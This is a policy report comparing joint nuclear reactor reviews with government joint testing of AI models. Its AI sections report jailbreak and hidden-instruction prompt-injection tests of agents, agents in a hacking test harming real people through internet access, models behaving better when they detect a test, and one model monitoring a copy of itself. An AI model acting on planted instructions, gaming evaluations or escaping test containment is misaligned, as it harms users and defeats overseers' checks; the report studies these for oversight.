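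- Argentina, China, Russia and Türkiye work on small and medium-sized water-cooled reactors built on land. They are drafting reports on the radioactive material that an accident could release and on acceptable results for risk calculations.

The Management Board now also requires every group to consider whether its reactors comply with the first principle of the Vienna Declaration, a 2015 commitment to design new plants to prevent accidents and to limit radioactive releases if an accident happens. In the first phase, groups mostly chose their own topics.

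The NEA lists three new publications from the programme for the year to June 2025: two work plans and the proceedings of one workshop. In its first phase, the programme averaged between two and three common positions a year. New groups need time to produce anything, and the VVER reports were nearly ready, but the programme's output doesn't yet support Ferapontov's statement in the 2023–24 report that its role was "rising from year to year".

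### Four narrower arrangements

Regulators outside the current programme have tried several ways to work together, mostly on small modular reactors, whose vendors hope to build many identical units in several countries. The table lists these arrangements roughly in order of how much one regulator relies on another.

| Arrangement | Regulators | What they examine | Degree of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
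| Joint early review of Nuward | France, Finland, Czechia, then also Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands | Selected topics, before any licence application | Low: they compare views |
| Joint early review of the LDR-50 | Finland, Czechia, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine | A concept that Finland had already assessed | Low: each judges by its own rules, with Finland's assessment to hand |
| BWRX-300 collaboration | US and Canada, joined by the UK | Selected topics, during parallel national reviews | Moderate: each can use the others' evaluations |
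| US-UK agreement | US and UK | Design reviews divided by subject | High: each recognises the other's assessments after checks |

None of these arrangements takes the final decision away from a national regulator.

### The joint early reviews

In a joint early review, regulators examine parts of a design before anyone applies for a licence. Nuward, a French design for a plant with two 170-megawatt reactors, was the first to be reviewed this way. The French regulator led a pilot review, completed in September 2023, with its Finnish and Czech counterparts. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they looked at general safety objectives, the accidents the plant must withstand, passive cooling, computer codes, risk calculations and the effects of putting two reactors in one building. The Polish, Swedish and Dutch regulators joined for a second phase, which added containment barriers,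 the radiological consequences of accidents, and the electrical and control systems.

These subjects were familiar from the EPR, but the timing was better because Nuward's designers could still change almost anything. Eero Virtanen of STUK said the project had shown how different interpretations of safety requirements can affect a reactor's final design.

The disadvantage of starting early is that the design may change. EDF announced in July 2024 that it would rework Nuward around existing and proven technology, and later relaunched development. Some of the regulators' technical conclusions may therefore describe a reactor that nobody will build, although what they learned about one another's requirements is still useful. In their final report, the regulators concluded that joint review identifies technical differences faster than separate licensing would, which is plausible but is the participants'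 own judgement.

The review of the LDR-50 tested whether several regulators could use an assessment that one of them had already done. The LDR-50 is a small Finnish reactor that Steady Energy has designed to heat buildings. It produces 50 megawatts of heat and no electricity. STUK drafted an assessment of the concept in 2025 and found that the plant could be designed to meet safety requirements. That October it invited the Czech, Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian regulators to examine the concept, each under its own rules.

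World Nuclear News' *International safety review of Finnish SMR design completed* (2026) reports the results, which STUK published in a summary in July 2026. The regulators reached broadly similar conclusions. They viewed the layers of protection and the passive safety features favourably, and found no fundamental obstacle to further development in the areas they examined. They also said licensing would need much more detailed analysis, including of accidents and emergencies. They did not adopt a joint position, so the review was even less binding than an MDEP common position.

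Teemu Soukki, the STUK inspector in charge, said that using one country's assessment in another is "not straightforward" and that the first regulator has to plan for it while preparing the assessment. A regulator writing only for itself can refer to national rules without explaining them, and may not record which conclusions depend on those rules. A foreign regulator then has to work that out before using the assessment.

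The regulators' conclusion covered only selected areas of an unfinished concept. The chief executive of Steady Energy, the vendor, drew a broader one, saying it was a very positive signal that the regulators had found no fundamental obstacle to building the reactor in line with their national requirements. Companies will naturally use early reviews to attract customers, so regulators need to be clear about what they have not examined.

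Observing another regulator's review takes even less effort than a joint early review. ONR has let the Czech, Dutch, Finnish, Polish and Swedish regulators watch its meetings with Rolls-Royce SMR, which is seeking British acceptance for a 470-megawatt reactor. According to ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026), this was the first time foreign regulators had observed a generic design assessment. Sweden may already have benefited. A Swedish utility chose the Rolls-Royce reactor in June 2026, and the British and Swedish regulators then held a workshop on small reactors. ONR announced the workshop on 10 September in a notice that the campaign website nuclear-news reposted as *Building the foundations for regulatory collaboration* (2026).

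### Parallel reviews of the BWRX-300

The BWRX-300 is a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. In September 2022, the American and Canadian regulators signed a charter to work on it jointly. Britain's ONR joined in 2024, after the three agencies signed a wider memorandum on small and advanced reactors. ONR (2024) presented the memorandum as a way to make their reviews more efficient.

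The regulators choose a topic, agree on a work plan with deadlines, and review the vendor's documents together. They try to reach a common technical position, partly so that the vendor can keep one standard design. NRC's *Collaborative Projects* lists fuel, the method for analysing the containment, and a containment structure of steel plates and concrete among the finished topics. In May 2026 the regulators were still working on safety strategy, control systems and the reactor's stability.

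The American and Canadian regulators use the same approach for other designs. It avoids much of the trouble MDEP had with confidential documents, because the vendor gives the same document to each regulator and neither has to pass it on. In April 2024, for instance, Westinghouse sent both regulators a report on building its eVinci microreactor in a factory, and they published joint conclusions in December 2025. The approach works best when the vendor wants both approvals at about the same time.

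ONR says its BWRX-300 assessment used a joint American and Canadian review of advanced construction techniques and a detailed Canadian review of how reliably the reactor's separate shutdown systems would work. The vendor also explained its control systems to all three regulators in one presentation. ONR finished the assessment in December 2025, less than two years after the government requested it. It carried out only the first two steps of its process and did not give the design final acceptance, so the time taken is not comparable with that of the much longer AP1000 review.

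Companies have more influence here than they had in MDEP. The three regulators belong to a six-party group with the vendor and two electricity companies, Ontario Power Generation and the Tennessee Valley Authority. The group meets twice a year at working level and twice at chief executive level. ONR writes that the companies are "engaged in setting the direction" of the cooperation and following its progress. Their involvement makes regulators more likely to work on subjects that matter to actual projects. It also gives the companies a say in which subjects the regulators examine together, although each regulator can still raise any issue in its own review.

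The three regulators' plans later diverged. Canada licensed construction of the first BWRX-300 in April 2025, and the NRC had approved one for the Tennessee Valley Authority by late October 2026 (Fletcher, 2026, *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*, Forbes). Britain's state nuclear company chose a different reactor for its first small plant, and ONR greatly reduced its role in the work. A small group can form quickly around a reactor, but it gives a regulator no reason to stay once its own country loses interest. MDEP had lost members for the same reason.

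### The US-UK agreement

The NRC and ONR renewed their memorandum of understanding on 15 September 2025 and added several new commitments. In NRC's *U.S., U.K. Nuclear Regulators Renew, Expand Cooperation* (2025), the agencies and England's Environment Agency set out how they would work:

- They aim to finish a reactor design review within two years and a site licence within one.
- When both are reviewing a design, each regulator leads on particular subjects and recognises the other's assessment of the rest.
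- When one has already assessed a design, the other accepts as much of that work as it can.
- They concentrate on designs that are already in licensing in either country, or ready for it.

Dividing a review by subject is close to what Diaz wanted in 2005, though between two regulators instead of many. The 2025 agreement requires "appropriate due diligence", enough to comply with the law and keep each regulator's decision independent. This is looser than the detailed evaluation of foreign work that the NRC's commissioners insisted on in 2005. It could mean repeating the most important calculations or only checking that the other regulator followed its procedures, and both the savings and the risks depend on which.

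ONR reported in early 2026 that it was revising its guidance to put the commitments into practice and that projects already under way would continue under the old rules. The agencies were still working out how to share assessments.

The Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy, may be a good test of the third commitment. Britain's energy department told the regulators to begin assessing it in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). A month later the NRC's staff completed their safety evaluation for four Xe-100s at Long Mott in Texas and recommended that the commission make the findings needed for a construction permit. ONR will therefore have a finished American assessment to work from, though it covers a preliminary design. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) found reasonable assurance that the final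 design would have enough safety margin. If ONR needs more detail, it will have to get it from X-energy or wait for the next stage of the American review.

### The SMR-300 pilot

Holtec's SMR-300 is a pressurised water reactor of about 320 megawatts. Holtec wants to build two at Palisades in Michigan, under the name Pioneer, and others at Cottam in Nottinghamshire.

The reports that the SMR-300 is the pilot for US-UK cooperation come from outside the regulators. Beyond Nuclear, an American group that opposes nuclear power, wrote on 29 October 2026 that the regulators had chosen the design. Nuclear-news reposted the statement as *US/UK collaborate for nuclear "race to the bottom"?* (2026). Beyond Nuclear quotes a Reuters report that British authorities had made the Palisades project the "input reference design" for Holtec's generic design assessment. Neither regulator seems to have published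 terms for a pilot.

Using Palisades as the reference would be sensible because the British and American regulators would then examine the same version of the reactor, which the EPR regulators could not do.

Until then the two regulators had mainly exchanged information. Their staff sat in on some of each other's meetings with Holtec about control systems, and ONR planned to brief the NRC on its findings in March 2026. ONR saw little scope for doing more during its assessment because it would be the first regulator to reach a formal judgement on the design. The assessment ended in March 2026 with a statement on the fundamentals of the reactor, according to the Environment Agency's *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment* (2026). The NRC did not yet have an assessment to share in return. World Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage*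 reported that the British regulators left 14 observations for Holtec to resolve.

The American review has barely begun. Holtec filed the main safety report for its construction permit on 30 September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Second part of construction permit application submitted for SMRs at Palisades* (2026) and the NRC. On 23 November the NRC told Holtec in a letter, *Acceptance Review of the Pioneer Units 1 and 2 Construction Permit Application* (2026), that the application lacked information its staff needed for a detailed technical review. The NRC asked for the missing material by 5 February 2027 and said it would set a review schedule after that. The pilot has no published results, and Britain can't recognise a shared American assessment until the NRC has completed one.

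### The dispute over speed and safety

Beyond Nuclear calls the US-UK partnership a "race to the bottom". It argues that the two-year target replaces technical reviews of three or four years and comes from President Trump's executive orders, which are meant to speed up approvals and exports. In its view, regulators ordered to avoid duplication will be tempted to pass over open safety questions. It thinks the SMR-300 is a particularly bad choice for a pilot because nobody has built one and Holtec has never designed, built and operated a reactor of its own.

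The group also points to Holtec's cancelled share offering and to the old reactor at Palisades, where NRC inspections in 2024 found signs of cracking in 1,163 steam generator tubes. These may be reasons to watch the company closely, but they have little bearing on whether two regulators can safely share a review. Holtec bought the old reactor from another owner, and its tubes are not part of the SMR-300.

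The regulators do not appear to have answered Beyond Nuclear directly, but they generally say they can save time without lowering standards. When the agreement was renewed, David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, said that using each other's expertise would streamline regulation while maintaining safety. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, made a similar case to the British government in September 2026, six weeks before Beyond Nuclear's statement. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) quotes Finnerty as saying that ONR could be more agile and still "unwavering on safety" by concentrating on the work with the greatest benefit.

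Finnerty was responding to the kind of political pressure that worries Beyond Nuclear. A British government taskforce had called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation in November 2025, and ministers had asked regulators to reconsider how they judge acceptable risk. The agencies promising to keep standards are therefore under government instructions to go faster, though that doesn't make the reforms unsafe.

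The length of a review is a poor measure of its quality. Removing delays like Westinghouse's long pause in the British AP1000 review would not make a reactor less safe. A deadline also does not force a regulator to accept a weak application. In one limited example, the NRC refused to start its detailed review of the SMR-300. At that stage, its staff were checking whether the application was complete enough to review and had not yet judged the design.

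Mutual recognition is a more serious risk than the deadline, because a regulator that accepts a foreign assessment may miss problems like those ONR found in the already certified AP1000. The agreement allows for checks, but a regulator that checks everything will save little time. As a reasonable compromise, both regulators could examine the features that matter most in a severe accident, especially new ones, and divide the more routine subjects between them. The published commitments neither require this nor rule it out.

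Either approach needs experienced staff. The Environment Agency told ministers in September 2026 that finding enough nuclear specialists to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work would be "critical". Sharing reviews could ease the shortage, since two agencies would not each need an expert on every subject. But a regulator that stops doing its own work on a subject may eventually lose the people who could spot its partner's mistakes.

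## How governments test AI models together

The NRC and ONR can divide a design review between them because each has the legal power to require one. Few public bodies that test AI models have a similar power. These bodies mostly test models that are already public or that a company agrees to share with them before release.

Most of the published joint results come from tests of models that were already public, which were meant to improve testing methods. Only tests done before a model's release can influence that release. The American and British institutes published results from two joint tests of this kind in late 2024 and do not appear to have published any since.

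### The institutes and their network

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whether its name refers to safety, security or standards. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It was first called the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American institute (US AISI) later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It may have changed its name again, since UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a fellow technical authority.

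Both belong to a ten-member international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI (2026), which hosted the San Diego meeting, wrote two months later that it would continue to advocate for American interests and rigorous measurement in the network's discussions.

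The members have published three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models tested | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Mainly Singapore, with the UK leading on cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, with variations by France and South Korea | Names withheld | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |

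### One model, three different scores

In the first exercise, a pilot, three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the members knew at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models. This mattered little because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

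For the school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American institute scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporean at 89.9%. They then shared their code, compared the model's answers, and found that the differences came from how much text the model was allowed to write and how each institute's software picked out the final answer. Once they corrected this, the Singaporean institute's score rose to 96.2%.

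The reading test included some questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Its score combines precision, P (how much of the model's answer is right), and recall, R (how much of the right answer the model gives):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This time the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore's added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US institute asked the model to write out its reasoning and spent longer refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7.

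None of these scores is wrong. An institute testing the most a model can do should work hard on its prompts, while one testing ordinary use might keep them simple. But a reader who saw only the British and American figures could easily think they described two different models. The regulators who compared risk calculations for the EPR had a similar problem.

The American institute also ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were in English for every language, which may have widened the gap.

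### Harmful requests in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how the members divided the work. Singapore led the exercise and ran the tests in all ten languages. The other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and had people judge answers in languages they knew. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests independently, to see whether a different computing set-up affected the results.

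The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report names both models but does not identify which model got which score.

Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers from at least one of the models were acceptable. But on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

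A third AI model also graded the answers, since this is much cheaper than paying people to read thousands of them. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The most common reason was that an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the automatic grader often accepted such answers because of the warning.

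Testing also required local knowledge. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that one prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test for copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. A good translation would not have fixed this, since the right answer depended on the country.

Britain led a separate part of the exercise, in which members tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), they used a public benchmark called Cybench and an internal one that France had developed.

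### Agents that can act

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as email or web search to carry out a task. Nine members took part, all except the United States, although the hacking tests used software that the US government's CAISI had written. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest exercise the network had run.

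Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each of two agents got 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools so that their actions had no real effects. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A few were risky in ways that the user might not have noticed. In one, the user asked the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

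The results were much worse than in the second exercise, as the table shows. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much harder it is to make an agent safe.

| | Chat models, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of safe results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between human and automatic graders | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15–36% for one grader, 23–41% for the other |

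An agent failed a task if it did something dangerous or refused a harmless request, and on some tasks if it could not get its tools to work. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution.

The opposite error also occurred. On tasks involving sensitive information, the weaker agent did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers thought this was because it was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, which is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of good safeguards.

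The scores were also imprecise. Each came from a single run, and three tasks were enough to change a score by two points. The Canadian and French contributions give different English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1% and 60%. South Korea varied how random the agent's output was and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models usually did better in its tests, with one exception it could not explain.

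Both automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they were usually more lenient than people. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as harmless. An institute that relied on them alone would probably have overestimated how safe the agents were.

### The hacking tests

Britain led the hacking tests. Only two other members, Australia and the EU's AI Office, helped run them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three members gave two open models 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. Each model tried each task ten times. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results.

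The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, while most settings made little difference. Neither new instructions nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes.

The detailed results show that Model E did worse as its output became more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. The summary of findings reverses the two models, presumably by mistake.

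Repeating the tests was worthwhile because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. A single attempt could have given the wrong impression of more than half the tasks. The results became steadier over the first five attempts but hardly any steadier after that.

The institutes also found faults in the tests themselves. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or time-outs, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts at it to fail. Such faults are worrying in a safety test because they make a model look less capable of hacking than it is.

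### Who controlled the tests

The members played unequal roles in the three exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the leaders always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, it reviewed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks, and graders scored them using Singapore's framework. Kenya therefore helped decide what to test, but there is no record that it gained the ability to repeat the test on its own.

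Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of an exercise. This would give more institutes practical experience, but it would make results harder to compare unless the institutes agreed on settings first. The published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money does not fully explain the pattern.

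Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network has since concentrated on guidance. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, it presented its first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance from a model and finding errors. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members planned to work on more guidance, especially for agents.

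Individual members have also published advice. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it. The three joint exercises were not designed to inform a release decision, so they offer little experience of planning tests this way.

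### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes came closer to informing a release in late 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They also tested what a version of OpenAI's o1 could do in biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

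MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude, so "joint" slightly overstates how closely they worked together. The American institute, for example, developed its own automatic grader to check the model's safeguards. Each institute could learn from the other's results, but two different tests are less useful than the pilot for finding out why scores disagree.

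The institutes published their Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Anthropic could have used the findings before the public had access to them.

More recent published tests seem to come from single institutes. In 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos later completed all of them.

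Results from these tests can go out of date within months. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

CAISI ran its own tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and compared it with American models. It tested the closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off. Testing this way gives a better idea of what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, but it usually requires the company's help, even after the model is public.

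### What the American government can see and stop

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August.

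The government has also acted without a company's consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Lawfare's analysis, the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, but the arrangement is not a normal licensing system. A nuclear licence has published conditions, and the regulator must explain its decision. The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic came from export law, so a company could cooperate fully with the voluntary tests and still face an order to withdraw its model.

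It is also unclear what would count as a bad result or who would decide how to respond. The Information reported in November 2026 that the government was still withholding information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore know the maximum length of early access but little about confidentiality or the consequences of a test.

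### Britain's uncertain access

UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make them share a model, and the institute wrote in October 2026 that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. If it found a serious problem, it could tell the company and the British government, but it could not block the release.

UK AISI's access to new models also depended on Washington. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic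 had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

The request was for a delay, not a permanent ban. But a delay past the release date removes the main advantage of early access, which is the chance to get problems fixed before the public can use the model.

The Trump administration reportedly changed its mind within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report, reported that American companies could again share models with UK AISI before release. The White House and the companies had not confirmed this when Reuters published the story on 12 October. Even if the report is right, the episode shows that a foreign government can interrupt Britain's access without changing any British law.

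In August, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take action against real people, and it paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It could not resume most testing until around 1 October, so even with early access to the September models, it could not have run its riskiest tests on them before release.

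### Terms for outside evaluators

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published clearer terms for some private evaluators than either government has for its own testers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

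OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

The right to publish gives these evaluators some influence, because a company would find it awkward to release a model that they had just criticised at its invitation. This is much weaker than a power to stop the release, and if publication is delayed long enough, the criticism could appear after the release. The company also still decides whether to give access. Anthropic's other evaluators see less than METR does and have more limited rights to publish.

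## Which steps could be applied to frontier AI models

No one seems to have proposed MDEP by name as a template for testing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and does not mention MDEP. The step-by-step comparison here is therefore new analysis based on the reactor record, and some of it is guesswork. It cites published AI proposals where they are relevant to a particular step.

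### The dispute over nuclear models

Most of the works in Hatz's review deal with the atomic bomb, arms control or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only a small and fairly recent group looks at how countries regulate nuclear power plants.

Supporters of the comparison with nuclear regulation propose different things. Cha (2024), in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, draws on the IAEA's safety rules for reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing several nuclear-style institutions, including a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It argues that this is manageable because frontier AI needs huge, visible infrastructure and scarce chips, so governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. In October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI called for AI to be regulated like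 nuclear power plants. According to Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, this would mean "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release.

Critics mostly attack the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, warns of the model's limitations. Hatz lists the usual objections: the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, and governments disagree about the risks. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises comparisons with nuclear weapons but thinks they draw attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. Backovsky and Bryson defended the nuclear model against its early critics in an essay published by CIRSD (2023), a policy centre. Hatz argues that even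 a poor match can be useful, because we learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Several of these objections do not apply to MDEP. Its members compared reviews of commercial products that companies had chosen to submit, and never had to find hidden material or catch a country breaking a treaty. That work is much closer to what AI institutes do. But AI develops far faster than reactors, and AI companies have more control over what a government can see.

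### A mandate that binds nobody

Under MDEP's basic rule, no joint conclusion binds a member. AI institutes could copy this rule almost unchanged, and their international network already works in roughly this way. The rule makes it easy to join, and no country has to change its laws first.

The main objection is that many AI institutes, unlike reactor regulators, have no power to refuse a licence. EDF and Areva changed the British EPR because they needed British approval. If UK AISI signed a joint finding about an AI model, it would have to persuade the company to act on it.

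Some governments do have power over AI companies. The EU's AI Office, unlike UK AISI, can investigate possible breaches of the law (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Looking Ahead*). The American government has shown that it can get a model withdrawn. In August 2026 Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that European users had lost two Anthropic models solely because of an American decision, and that they had no say in it and no right of appeal. A joint finding could therefore matter a great deal if it reached Brussels or Washington.

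Another reply is that governments could create the missing powers. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also suggested a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. But the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

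The objection is largely right. Governments can learn more through joint testing, but they still need the power to act on the results. MDEP did not face this problem because its members already had that power.

AI institutes would also need to organise their groups differently. The EPR group worked on one design for about thirteen years, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months. A group devoted to one developer, or to one danger such as hacking, would have time to apply what it learned to later models.

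### Sharing what a company has disclosed

Under MDEP's confidentiality protocol, a regulator could pass on a document only with the consent of the regulator that had supplied it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes similar caution for AI. Before sharing information, an AI safety institute would check whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

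| What the institute should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards and software for testing, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts of risk, results of pre-release tests once the model is public |
| Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, model weights, detailed reports of security breaches at AI companies |

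The last row contains the information most likely to change a release decision. If institutes followed this scheme, most members of a ten-member network would learn of a serious problem only after the public had access to the model.

Thurnherr's caution is understandable, because a company that distrusts an institute can stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers can do little about that. A reactor vendor that stopped cooperating with its regulator would usually have to give up its licence application. Unlike under MDEP's protocol, the AI company should probably be a party to the agreement and decide in advance which institutes may see which information.

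The American and Canadian nuclear regulators avoid many confidentiality problems by having the vendor send the same report to both, so neither has to forward it to the other. An AI company could likewise give several institutes access to the same version of a model. The institutes would also need the same depth of access, because one that can examine the model's internal workings may learn things that another cannot learn from the model's answers. However, deeper access makes theft or tampering more likely, so a company might reasonably offer it to two institutes but not to ten.

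The MDEP method that took the least effort was to exchange questions instead of documents. This could work for many AI risks. If one institute noticed that a model behaved better when it detected signs of a test, it could tell others to check for this without revealing anything about how the model works. But sharing some questions is itself dangerous, which is rarely true of a nuclear regulator's question about a valve. Thurnherr notes that methods for drawing out a dangerous capability could also help someone misuse it.

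### Common positions on a model

The network's guidance on good testing is its nearest equivalent to MDEP's generic positions. The network has not published a joint safety finding about a particular model like the EPR regulators' finding on control systems.

Such a finding could be short, giving the model version, the test dates, the institutes that ran the tests, and what they agreed on. Institutes that had only read the results could use MDEP's "no objection" category, so that readers would not assume every institute that signed had run its own tests.

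The EPR regulators could agree partly because they already shared the principle that a safety system should not fail together with the control system it backs up. A similar principle might work for AI. Companies can use one AI model to monitor another, but if both are copies of the same model, the same trick may work on both. Institutes could test for this weakness and report it jointly without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

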